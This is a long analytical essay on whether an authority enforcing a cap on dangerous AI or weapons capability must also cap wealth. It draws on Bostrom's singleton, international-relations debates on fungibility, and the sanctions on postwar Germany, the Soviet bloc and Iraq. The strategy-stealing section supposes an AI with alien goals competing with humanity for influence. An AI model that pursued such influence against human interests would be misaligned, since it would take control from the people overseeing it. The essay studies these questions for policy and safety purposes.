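# Can dangerous capability be capped without capping wealth?

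## The argument that a cap on capability needs a cap on wealth

A capability cap is a rule under which one authority stops everybody else from building AI systems or weapons strong enough to overpower others or cause a catastrophe. Proposals differ mostly in who the authority is: a treaty organisation with inspectors, a dominant state, or a "guardian" AI that leaves people alone until somebody starts work on a forbidden machine. They are attractive because the authority forbids only one narrow class of things and leaves people free to do the rest, including getting rich. But it may not be possible to let people get rich without also letting them become dangerous. Money buys computer chips, energy and engineers, and increasingly AI that does the engineers' work. If a rich enough actor can always turn its money into forbidden capability, an authority that wants to remain the most powerful may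 have to limit wealth too.

The most general name for an authority of this kind is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his definition, that agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation. The concept is wider than world government, since it covers a democratic world republic or a dictatorship but also a friendly superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) or a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. The agency need not intervene much. Bostrom imagined a machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions while the inhabitants barely notice it.

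An agency might reach this position by gaining what Bostrom called a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology. AI safety writers usually call this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Bostrom wrote that once ahead, the agency could keep others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". Holding others back in this way is close to a cap on capability alone, though an agency with power over taxation could go further.

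Capping wealth as well as capability has a particular danger under a singleton. Today, a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors and people to its neighbours, and it can look abroad for better models. Bostrom pointed out that a bad singleton would lack these correctives. If a world authority capped wealth needlessly, it would have no richer neighbour to learn from, so it ought to have a strong argument before it tries.

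### The argument in premises

Take wealth to mean the output and assets that an actor can direct to any purpose, and dangerous capability to mean the ability, through AI or weapons, to overpower others or cause a catastrophe. The argument then has four lines:

1. The authority must keep every other actor below some level of dangerous capability.
2. Wealth converts into dangerous capability cheaply and quickly.
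3. The authority cannot see the conversion in time, or cannot stop it in time.
4. Therefore the authority must cap wealth.

Let *W* be the wealth an actor can commit, *r* the conversion rate (how much capability each unit of wealth buys), and *K* the level of capability the authority cannot tolerate. The actor can afford to reach *K* when *r* × *W* ≥ *K*. Let *T* be the conversion time, which is how long the actor takes to turn the wealth into capability, and *D* the time the authority takes to notice and intervene. The actor reaches *K* before the authority can stop it only when *r* × *W* ≥ *K* and *T* < *D*. Capping *W* is one way to prevent this, but the authority could also lower *r*, lengthen *T* or shorten *D*.

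The conclusion depends on every premise. If defence were so strong that nobody could hurt anybody, there would be no dangerous threshold to enforce. If converting wealth into capability were very expensive, an actor could grow rich for generations without coming near *K*. If conversion were slow, the authority would have years to respond. If it were cheap and quick but took place openly, in buildings that need their own power stations, the authority could inspect the buildings without capping wealth. Judging the argument therefore requires estimates of the conversion rate, the conversion time, and the visibility of the conversion, which largely determines *D*.

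The inequalities also create two problems for capping wealth. A wealth cap has to keep *W* below *K*/*r*, so the cap has to fall whenever capability gets cheaper. And if an ordinary country could already afford the forbidden level of capability out of this year's budget, stopping growth would not be enough, and the authority would have to make people poorer. The argument is strongest when present wealth is below *K*/*r* but foreseeable growth would push it above.

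The argument also depends on whether *K* measures the capability to overpower the authority or to cause a catastrophe. Overpowering the authority depends on relative strength. If the authority's forces grow in step with everybody's income, a rival twice as rich faces an authority twice as strong, and general growth leaves the balance roughly unchanged. The capability to cause a catastrophe is closer to absolute, since a larger government budget does not make an engineered plague less deadly, though it may improve the defences against it. An authority that fears only for its own position therefore has much less reason to limit everyone's wealth than one that fears a plague.

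### Three meanings of "a cap on wealth"

A general cap limits total output, income or investment, while a narrow cap limits one input or activity, such as AI chips or large training runs. "Capping wealth" means a general cap, but the phrase covers three quite different policies.

In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a cap on the level of wealth would freeze output at some figure, perhaps today's. A cap on the growth rate would let output grow indefinitely but more slowly. At 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years. A cap on acceleration would let the economy keep growing at 3%, doubling about every 23 years, and would forbid only a jump to something like 30%, which would double output in under three years. Such a jump might come with an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds itself up because AI does the AI research.

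An acceleration cap sacrifices far less wealth than a level cap. A century of 3% annual growth would make people about 19 times richer, so an acceleration cap is compatible with much of what is now meant by prosperity. A level cap set at today's output would leave people no richer than they are now.

Each policy also answers a different version of the argument. A level cap targets *r* × *W* ≥ *K* directly. A growth cap only delays the crossing of a fixed line, which helps if the authority expects to have better inspectors by then. An acceleration cap addresses the other inequality. Inspectors, courts and treaty conferences move at a human pace, and an economy that doubles in three years may outrun them where one that doubles in 23 would not. The slowness of authorities therefore justifies, at most, an acceleration cap. Justifying a level cap would require showing that an actor of moderate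 wealth could cross the line even under a watchful and prompt authority.

### Whether power is fungible

The claim that wealth converts cheaply and quickly is a claim about fungibility, which is how easily one resource can be turned into another. Scholars of international relations had argued about fungibility for decades before anyone applied the question to AI. It mattered to them because balance-of-power theory explains the behaviour of states by their relative strength, which requires adding up armies, money, territory and other resources into one quantity. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) explains that this works only if the resources can substitute for one another without much loss, so that power behaves in politics roughly as money behaves in an economy.

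Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is a leading modern version of this approach, argued that power is fungible, and Robert Art argued the same of military force. Art, in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), and Waltz, a few years later, suggested that power becomes more fungible the more of it a state has. If they are right, the authority should worry about a very rich actor both because its budget is large and because its resources would be easier to redirect.

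David Baldwin argued the opposite for much of his career. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), he argued that the owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory because a market sets a price on both, while the owner of a nuclear deterrent will have difficulty turning it into leadership of the Third World because no such market exists. Some resources even become liabilities in the wrong setting. A candidate who threatened the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack, for example, would be sure to lose the mayoral election. Baldwin therefore thought that a strong country that fails to get its way may have had the wrong resources for the situation, rather than having used good ones badly. He compared this to holding a good bridge hand in a game of poker. On his account, nobody can say how powerful an actor is without saying whom it is trying to influence and on what matter.

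Baldwin also answered Waltz and Art directly. In *Power and International Relations*, he observed that rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount, and having a larger amount is a separate advantage. He thought the contrary claim rested either on a confusion or on a logic that nobody had yet spelled out. A large fixed cost might supply that logic. If the smallest useful chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, a poor country's first billion buys no chip production, while a rich country's extra billion may complete the factory. That would partly support Waltz and Art's position, but only for goods that come in very large units.

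The argument for a wealth cap does not depend much on who wins this dispute. An actor with a larger budget can buy more capability whether or not each of its dollars is special, and its total capability determines whether it crosses the line. Baldwin also ranked money near the top of his list of fungible resources, and wealth is largely money or things that sell for money. His hardest cases instead involve converting weapons into influence, or one kind of influence into another.

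Baldwin says money is fungible "in a market economy", and the qualification matters. A dollar buys a car or a haircut because somebody sells them. Whether it buys dangerous capability depends on whether somebody sells that, and an authority can act against the sellers. To illustrate uneven power, Baldwin compares Japan, which may have more influence in economic than in military matters, with North Korea, where the reverse may hold. A cap on wealth would heavily constrain a country like Japan and might do little to constrain one like North Korea.

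An authority would need to know the shortest time in which a determined actor could convert wealth into dangerous capability. The American example doesn't establish that minimum. According to Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?*, the American economy had led the world for some 70 years before the country became a military superpower, but it may have been able to arm much sooner.

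Art continued his exchange with Baldwin in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (Art 1999). By Guzzini's summary, he insisted that leaders sometimes form a rough sense of one another's capabilities even though no clean measure exists. Guzzini replied that this rough sense is a convention and works only while the parties share it. A treaty that capped "capability" in general would depend on such a convention from the start, and more heavily than a treaty that counted chips.

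### Whether resources buy a proportional share of the future

In writing about AI, the strategy-stealing assumption comes closest to the Waltz and Art position. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, begins with a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of it. Jessica Taylor had already made this symmetry argument. Christiano named the assumption it rests on, that whatever strategy the AI uses, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that gains it a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence whose holders can decide later how to use it.

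If this held exactly, it would be an argument against capping growth. An authority with nine tenths of the world's resources could expect to keep nine tenths of the influence however rich everyone else became, as long as the proportions stayed the same. At most it would need to cap others' share of resources, and total output could still rise.

Christiano did not think the assumption held exactly, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, several of which involve wealth. If the AI devotes everything it has to long-run influence while the humans devote a tenth, the AI could end up with closer to 10% than 1%. He noted that a majority might recover this by taxing savers, which is a mild wealth cap. Other failures do not depend on the size of anyone's budget. A 1% minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, and the majority could not copy the threat because it wants the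 world to survive. He still judged the assumption good enough to serve as a default, but added that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad as well as copy its strategies. A capability cap stops the minority in this way, and it does not require the minority to be poor, provided the majority finds out in time.

Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the assumption, objects that the symmetry argument needs a zero-sum contest, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Lukas Finnveden made the same point in a comment under Christiano's post. Dai uses a toy game to show why this matters. At most one of two players can win. The cautious player values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2, and mutual ruin at 0. The reckless player values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each player in turn can pass, surrender, or press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance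 of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The cautious player moves first and reasons backwards. The reckless player will press if it gets a turn, since pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth 1.5. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the cautious player, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders at once. The reckless player takes everything because it does not mind ruin, even though both players have identical buttons and odds.

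In a contest of that sort, equal resources do not bring equal influence. The danger comes from the button, so capping the reckless player's income would have changed the outcome only if the cap had kept the player from affording one.

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished arms races from competition with rivals whose values give them an edge. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain from an agreement. His example of the other kind of rival is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agreement doesn't help against them because they gain nothing from slowing down. He said the classic remedy is to constrain such rivals by force, and the limits he listed cover growth and technical progress as well as military build-up. He found this prospect frightening because the same controls could bring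 tyranny or stagnation, but he thought the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on locust-like agents. The case for limiting growth is strongest against a true locust, because it puts all its income back into expansion and its share of wealth keeps rising, while most countries and firms spend much of their income on other things.

### Two equally rich countries

Suppose that Arven and Belmor each produce $2 trillion a year, and that each government decides to put 1% of that, $20 billion, into forbidden AI. Both need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which can be measured in H100-equivalents, the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Arven can buy chips on the open market. At $40,000 each, including the building and power supply, $20 billion buys 500,000 of them within a year or two. Chip makers refuse to sell to Belmor, which is what governments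 try to achieve with real export controls. Belmor finds a smuggler who can deliver 10,000 chips a year at $100,000 each. That uses $1 billion, and Belmor can't buy any compute with the other $19 billion.

If both countries double their output and keep to the same 1%, Arven gets a million chips and Belmor still gets 10,000. Extra wealth buys capability at a steady rate in Arven, but in Belmor it buys none past the first billion dollars. Capping Belmor's economy would therefore do its people great harm without making anyone safer. Capping Arven's economy would reduce the danger, but so would extending the sellers' refusal to Arven, with much less harm to its people.

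The refusal works because chips in this story are a chokepoint, meaning an input that capability needs, that few can supply and that has few substitutes. Belmor will look for a way round the refusal with its idle $19 billion. The government might rent Arven's machines through a front company, or build its own chip industry. The time needed to build that industry is a large part of Belmor's breakout time, which is how long an actor that has kept to a cap would need to exceed it after deciding to. If building the industry takes ten years and the factories show up on satellite photographs, the authority can leave Belmor's wealth uncapped and watch for construction. If it takes two years and the factories look like any other buildings, a richer Belmor can build more of them, which again gives the authority a reason to cap its wealth.

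## Checking the record: wealth, war and attempts to hold an economy down

Real governments have faced choices like those in the invented case of Arven and Belmor. Three times since 1944, a group of powerful states tried to keep a rival weak by holding down its economy. The Allies did this in occupied Germany, the Western bloc in its trade with the Soviet Union, and the United Nations in Iraq. Each time, they ended up narrowing the limits. How much these cases prove depends on how closely wealth and military power are linked. Scholars have tested that link by asking whether richer countries win their wars and how much of a country's extra income goes to its army.

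### Whether richer countries win

Political scientists who want to predict wars often compare the size of countries' economies or their scores on the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military spending and soldiers. Michael Beckley (2018) argued in *The Power of Nations* that both measures are misleading because they count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to sustain itself. A country with hundreds of millions of poor farmers may have a large economy, but the farmers eat most of what they grow, and the government spends much of the rest on policing, protecting and serving them. Only the remainder, which Beckley called net resources, can be used against other countries.

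Nobody has accounts of net resources going back two centuries, so Beckley used GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a stand-in. GDP measures the size of an economy, and GDP per person roughly measures how much a country has left over after its costs. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1870 was almost twice the size of Britain's, at about $190 billion against $100 billion in 1990 prices. But income per person was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain, so Beckley's measure gives Britain a lead of more than three to one. That fits the history better than GDP alone, since Britain had by then beaten China in two wars. The measure is still rough, because on the same estimates it puts the two countries about level in 1850, eight years after Britain had won the first of those wars.

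Beckley found that net resources predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross resources did. When he reran recent statistical studies from leading journals with his measure in place of the usual ones, most of them fitted their data better.

These results support the argument for a wealth cap in one respect. If a country's population stays the same, doubling its GDP quadruples the product, so growth makes a poor and populous country stronger faster than its GDP suggests. But the product only measures relative strength, which doesn't change when all countries share in the growth. It also poorly predicts who could cause a catastrophe, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 when its economy was a tiny fraction of South Korea's. A much richer country can also lose a war, as the United States did in Vietnam.

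### How much of an extra dollar goes to arms

Development aid offers a natural test of fungibility, because donors give it for stated purposes and the rules forbid military use. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) describes a British project to train and equip the Lebanese army that didn't qualify as development aid. But the rules can't stop a government from using aid to build a clinic it would have built anyway, then buying tanks with the money it saved. The paper cites a University of Washington estimate that for every dollar of health aid given directly to governments, the recipients cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14, though nobody could trace where the savings went.

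The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler studied whether aid ends up funding the military, and their answer changed over five years. *Military Expenditure* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2002) used data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, averaged over five-year periods, to estimate what determines the share of GDP that a government spends on its military. Aid had no detectable effect, with an estimated coefficient of 0.002 and a standard error of 0.031. Collier (2006), in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, concluded that recipients wanted to spend more on arms but that donors must be watching them closely enough to prevent it.

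Then Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, changed their method and reported that aid was an important determinant of military spending after all, and that it fuelled regional arms races. A simple correlation can hide the effect if donors cut aid to governments that arm. So they used an instrument, meaning something that would raise a country's aid without otherwise affecting its military spending. Theirs was how close the recipient was to the five largest donors in UN votes, language, religion and geography. By this method, an increase in aid of one percentage point of GDP raised military spending by about 3.3%.

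The two papers together allow a rough estimate of how much aid leaks into military spending. The average country in the 2002 data spent 3.4% of GDP on its military, and a 3.3% increase in that is about 0.11% of GDP, so a dollar of aid went with about 11 cents of extra military spending. Shortform's *Does Foreign Aid Work?*, a summary of Collier's later views, gives the same 11% and adds that aid paid for about 40% of Africa's military budgets. If so, a small share of aid can make up a large share of the recipient's military budget.

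Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubted the instrument that Collier and Hoeffler's estimate depends on. A country close to a major donor may keep a small army because it expects the donor to protect it, so closeness would affect the army directly as well as through aid. This would make the estimate too low. But a close ally might instead arm because the donor wants it to, which would make the estimate too high. The data don't show which effect is bigger.

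Langlotz and Potrafke used a different instrument, based on how fragmented donor governments were. Fragmented governments tend to spend more on everything, including aid, and habitual recipients get most of the increase. Across 124 countries from 1975 to 2012, they found no effect of aid on military spending once they accounted for outliers, of which Liberia was the most extreme. They did find an effect in countries that depended on aid and were prone to conflict. They also discuss a 2012 study by Kono and Montinola, which found that aid raised military spending under autocracies but not under democracies. Tian and Lopes da Silva criticised the use of five-year averages, because a government sets its military budget based on what it received the year before. They also found that war explains much of the association in low-income states, since it increases both military spending and the need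 for aid.

On this evidence, between nothing and about a tenth of an extra dollar goes to the military, and more where there is war or a dictator. If the same held for income in general, an authority that held back a country's growth to keep its army small would take away a dollar of income for every ten cents or so that it kept from the military.

But income is different from aid, and the 2002 regression is less reassuring about income. The share of GDP that governments spend on the military rises with income per person, so Collier and Hoeffler called security a luxury. Their coefficient implies that when income per person doubles, the share rises by about 0.64 percentage points. A country that starts at 3.4% of GDP would go to about 4%, and its military budget would be about 2.4 times as large. Politics matters at least as much, since a full democracy spends about two percentage points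 of GDP less than a dictatorship. If that country also changed from a dictatorship to a democracy as its income doubled, its military budget would rise by only about a fifth.

Military budgets in their data ranged from 0.1% of GDP to 46%. An authority that fears a determined actor has to plan for the top of that range, and averages of peacetime budgets don't measure how fast a government could reach it. Their finding about neighbours still applies. Each percentage point of GDP that neighbours spend on arms raises a country's own spending by about 0.6 points. If several neighbours add the same amount, their responses to one another multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.603), or about 2.5. An agreement that prevents the first increase therefore also prevents the increases made in response, without limiting anyone's income.

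### Germany, 1944 to 1951

The Allies who planned for Germany's defeat had already seen a capability cap fail. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade an air force, but left most of the country's industry in place. Allied inspectors went home in 1927. Hitler openly repudiated the limits in 1935 and conquered most of Europe within seven years. Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, concluded that Germany would stay dangerous as long as it had heavy industry, and in September 1944 he proposed removing it. The Allies would strip the Ruhr, the coal and steel region in the west, of its industry and keep it from industrializing again. At a conference in Quebec that month, Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a statement that they looked forward to a Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character".

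Morgenthau relied on all the premises in the previous section. He reasoned that steel mills can make tanks, that a determined government can switch them over quickly, and that foreign inspectors will lose interest before that government does. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected that the rest of Europe depended on what the Ruhr produced. The plan leaked to the newspapers, and Roosevelt backed away from it within weeks. But its aim survived in milder form. In February 1946 a correspondent of *The Times*, in a report printed in New Zealand as *Disarmament in Germany*, wrote that all four occupying powers agreed on a drastic reduction of industry and a much more agricultural economy, and disagreed only over the scale.

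The four powers settled the scale in March 1946 in what became known as the Level of Industry plan. *Plan für Reparationen und den Nachkriegsstand der deutschen Wirtschaft* (Alliierte Kontrollbehörde, 1946) put the destruction of German war potential first among its principles and the payment of reparations second. It aimed to hold industry as a whole to roughly half its 1938 level. It banned some products, such as synthetic rubber and synthetic petrol, and limited others. The main limit was on steel. Germany could keep the capacity to make 7.5 million tons a year but could make only 5.8 million, about a quarter of the prewar level according to TIME. The Soviets had wanted 3 million and the British 12 million. The four powers settled electrical capacity last, at 9 million kilowatts, according to a telegram to Washington from Murphy (1946), the American political adviser in Germany.

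The steel ceiling limited only one material, but it came close to a general cap on the economy, because in the 1940s almost everything Germany could export or use to rebuild contained steel or was made by steel machines. Germany had lost much of its farmland in the east and had taken in millions of refugees, so it had to import food and pay for it with exports. Under the 1946 plan, those exports were to come largely from coal and from industries the plan did not restrict, such as textiles and ceramics. By August 1947 the British and Americans had revised the plan. In the revised text, available in GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, they calculated that exports from the unrestricted industries would have to rise by about 90% to meet the need on their own, which they called "obviously impracticable".

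Until exports recovered, British and American taxpayers paid for much of the food. Herbert Hoover, whom President Truman had sent to report on the German economy, wrote in March 1947 that Germany could become a pastoral state only if the Allies exterminated 25 million people or moved them elsewhere. In August the British and Americans raised the steel ceiling to 10.7 million tons for their two zones alone. According to TIME's *The Road Back*, they wanted a western Germany that could pay for itself and supply the rest of Europe with coal and machinery.

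The steel ceiling itself probably caused less of the hardship than this account suggests. West German mills made only about 3 million tons in 1947, well below the limit, because they were short of coal, transport and well-fed workers. TIME's experts thought reaching the new ceiling would take until 1951. The limits did more harm by discouraging investment in mills that the Allies might soon dismantle.

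Raising the limit was also diplomatically awkward. The UK Parliament's *Level of Industry Plan* records John Platts-Mills, a Labour MP, asking in the House of Commons whether a higher figure for the British and American zones would break the four-power agreement. The French, whom Germany had invaded three times in 70 years, refused to withdraw their objections, as the communiqué in GHDI's *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in Their Zones* (1947) shows. By 1949 the three western powers had agreed on a limit of 11.1 million tons, and in 1950 West German mills exceeded it. The Korean War had begun by then, and the Western governments wanted the steel for rearmament.

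France found another way to protect itself. In May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority that other countries could join. He said this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed the treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, and the Community replaced the old controls in 1952. Its High Authority could require firms to report large investment plans in advance. France therefore no longer had a say over how much steel Germany made, but it learned early what Germany was building. In the earlier inequality, this meant that France stopped holding down *W* and shortened *D*. By 1960 West Germany was making about 34 million tons of steel a year, almost six times the 1946 ceiling.

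The Allies did keep a narrow cap on West Germany, which promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and accepted inspections. It became one of the richest countries in the world without making them, so a narrow cap can outlast decades of growth. But West Germany also had American troops on its soil, an American guarantee against the Soviet Union and a government that wanted to keep both. Interwar Germany had none of these, and its cap failed. Wealth explains little of the difference, since West Germany was much richer than interwar Germany.

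### CoCom and the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1994

In November 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on which goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty, and every member had a veto. For most of its 44 years the members disagreed about how long the list should be.

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) described the disagreement as one between two strategies. In economic warfare, a state cuts trade with an adversary as far as it can to weaken the adversary's whole economy, and so its army. In a strategic embargo, the state withholds only the goods and technology that would directly and significantly strengthen the adversary's forces, and trades in the rest. These are the general cap and the narrow cap, imposed from outside through trade.

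The case for economic warfare rests on fungibility. If the Soviet Union buys Canadian wheat, its government can move tractors, fuel and young men out of farming and into arms production. Any other trade also makes the Soviet economy more efficient, or the Soviets would not engage in it. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, made this into a general theory. They called the effect a security externality, meaning that traders don't take into account what the other country's government will do with the gains from trade. Those gains help if they strengthen an ally and hurt if they strengthen an adversary, so governments should trade more freely with allies. Gowa and Mansfield tested this on the major powers' trade over 80 years from 1905. They found that alliances had a large effect on trade, and that the effect was stronger when the world had two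 main blocs than when it had several.

Their result shows that governments behave as though the externality is real, but not how much armament the trade pays for. That depends on the gain from trade, *g*, and the military's share of output, *m*. If the government keeps that share constant, its military budget rises by *g*. If it spends the entire gain on arms, the budget rises by *g*/*m*. Suppose that trade with the West made the Soviet economy 1% larger and the military took 15% of output, which is close to what the CIA estimated in the 1980s. The military budget would then rise by 1% in the first case and almost 7% in the second. At the leakage rate of 11 cents on the dollar that Collier and Hoeffler's work on aid implies, it would rise by about 0.7%. All of these increases are much smaller than what the Soviet Union could gain from a single technology that made its submarines hard to hear,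 which is why supporters of the narrow embargo thought they were giving up little.

The Americans began with economic warfare, and their allies largely went along after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. A general embargo cost the United States very little because it had never traded much with Eastern Europe, but Western Europe lost markets where it had traded for centuries. Once the war ended, Britain pressed for relaxation, and CoCom's members cut the embargo lists heavily in 1954 and again in 1958. From then on CoCom mostly ran a strategic embargo.

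American law was slower to change. In 1962 Congress told the government to consider whether an export would add to an adversary's "military or economic potential", and it didn't drop the economic part until 1969. But an American refusal to sell tractors did the Soviets no harm if they could buy them from a German firm.

The wider strategy returned in the 1980s. The Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, partly because the gas would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency it could spend on its military. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, ordered or encouraged their firms to honour the contracts. They also pointed out that Reagan had just resumed American grain sales to the Soviets, which, if resources are fungible, also freed resources for the military. The administration lifted the pipeline sanctions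 in November 1982, less than a year after imposing them.

The narrow embargo had problems too. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The West found out years later. Soviet intelligence ran a large programme to steal Western technology, and Soviet engineers built a whole family of computers by copying IBM's. A narrow cap fails to stop this kind of conversion. But the copies came years after the originals, and the Soviet Union never caught up in microelectronics. In 1976 an American task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, had argued that the controls should focus less on products and more on design and manufacturing know-how, because a country that learns to make computers can keep making them without buying more.

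Narrow controls cost the sellers money as well. A US National Academy of Sciences panel (1987) estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* that American export controls cost the country $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2% of its output.

Neither strategy prevented the Soviet Union from acquiring the capability the West most feared. It tested its first atomic bomb before CoCom began work, and its first thermonuclear device in 1953, when the embargo was at its broadest. Its economy grew quickly through the 1950s and slowed later, when trade with the West was much freer. Since the Soviet economy was large, rich in raw materials and run with little regard for foreign trade, an embargo could not reduce *W* by much. CoCom is therefore weak evidence against wealth caps, because an authority with the power to tax or to ration electricity could have reduced Soviet wealth far more. It is better evidence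 about how long coalitions last. The broad embargo lasted only while its members were frightened enough to accept the economic cost, and the narrow one survived until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The sanctions on Iraq came closer to capping a country's wealth than anything CoCom did, because Iraq depended on a single export, oil, which travelled by pipeline and tanker. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations Security Council banned nearly all trade with it, apart from medicine and, in some circumstances, food. The first aim was to force Iraq out of Kuwait. After an American-led coalition did that by war, the Council voted in April 1991 to keep the sanctions until Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, which inspectors would verify.

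So the sanctions now had two purposes. They gave Iraq a reason to disarm, since disarming would restore its income, and they capped its military power by denying the government the money to rebuild its arsenal. These purposes conflicted, because the first depended on lifting the sanctions once Iraq complied, and the second was best served by never lifting them. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which gave Saddam Hussein less reason to meet them.

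The sanctions did restrict the army. George Lopez and David Cortright reported in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to about $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because the war with Iran ended in 1988 and much of the army was destroyed in 1991. The sanctions also hurt the rest of the country. Inflation reduced a teacher's monthly salary to a few dollars, and most families came to rely on government rations. From the end of 1996 the Security Council let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds, under UN supervision, on food, medicine and other civilian goods.

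Scholars still argue about how many people died. Mohamed Ali and Iqbal Shah (2000), in *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq*, reported a large household survey that UNICEF ran with the Iraqi government. In the centre and south, which Saddam controlled, deaths of children under five rose from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. In the Kurdish north, which he didn't control, they fell slightly. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued, and this became the best-known figure about the sanctions.

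UNICEF's 1999 estimate that child mortality in Iraq had doubled under sanctions is probably wrong. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared it with several surveys from after the American invasion of 2003, in which researchers asked mothers about the same years. None of these surveys found a large rise after 1990, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 survey. Mothers do sometimes leave out children who died long ago, so the later surveys could be too low. But to be consistent with UNICEF's, they would have to miss more than half of the deaths in the 1990s and not in other years. The government had an obvious motive for inflating the number in 1999, and no one had a similar motive afterwards. The sanctions still did serious harm even if child mortality didn't double,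 because they impoverished some 20 million people for over a decade.

The governments that imposed the sanctions were losing the public argument over them, and smuggling was growing. The United States and Britain had placed about $5 billion of civilian contracts on hold because water pumps, fertiliser and vehicles might have military uses. In May 2002 the Security Council reversed the procedure by adopting a Goods Review List, several hundred pages of items with possible military uses, and letting Iraq buy anything not on it without the approval of the Council's sanctions committee. Inspectors would examine the listed items. Iraq's income remained under UN control, so this was a narrow cap on imports within what remained of a general cap. It was in force for less than a year before the invasion, which was too short to show whether it would have worked.

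After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about a thousand people, looked for the weapons. Its report, written under Charles Duelfer (2004), concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year, and made no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam wanted to regain these capabilities once the sanctions were gone, but his first priority was ending the sanctions. This supports the lever explanation at least as much as the cap explanation, because Iraq gave up most of its weapons in the first year, when it still hoped for early relief and long before a decade of poverty could have made them unaffordable.

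The report also contains the best evidence for the opposite side, that more wealth did mean more forbidden capability. As oil money came back after 1996, Iraq spent some of it on arms. The budget of the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's weapons factories, grew many times over by 2003, and Iraq developed a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that flew further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed. But UN inspectors returned in November 2002, measured the missiles, and were destroying them by March 2003.

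How well inspection worked depended on how visible a weapons programme was. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret programme that employed thousands of people at undeclared ones. After 1991 inspectors had the right to go anywhere and found it quickly. They took four years to uncover the biological weapons programme. Iraq had produced anthrax at Al Hakam, a plant it said made animal feed, and admitted the programme's full extent only in August 1995, around the time that Saddam's son-in-law, who knew about it, defected. No limit on national income that still let Iraqis eat would have stopped the government from running a plant of that size.

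### What the three cases share, and whether AI changes it

In all three cases the enforcing powers began with broad limits, when they trusted neither the rival nor their own ability to watch it, and later moved towards narrow limits and inspection. Britain and America got tired of feeding Germans, the European members of CoCom wanted their customers back, and the governments that enforced the Iraqi sanctions were losing public support. These pressures, rather than proof that narrow limits were safe, brought about the change. Even so, a cap can't be relied on if its own enforcers won't bear the burden of it, however sound the argument for it was. A general cap burdens them every year, while the war it is supposed to prevent may never come, so they are under constant pressure to loosen it.

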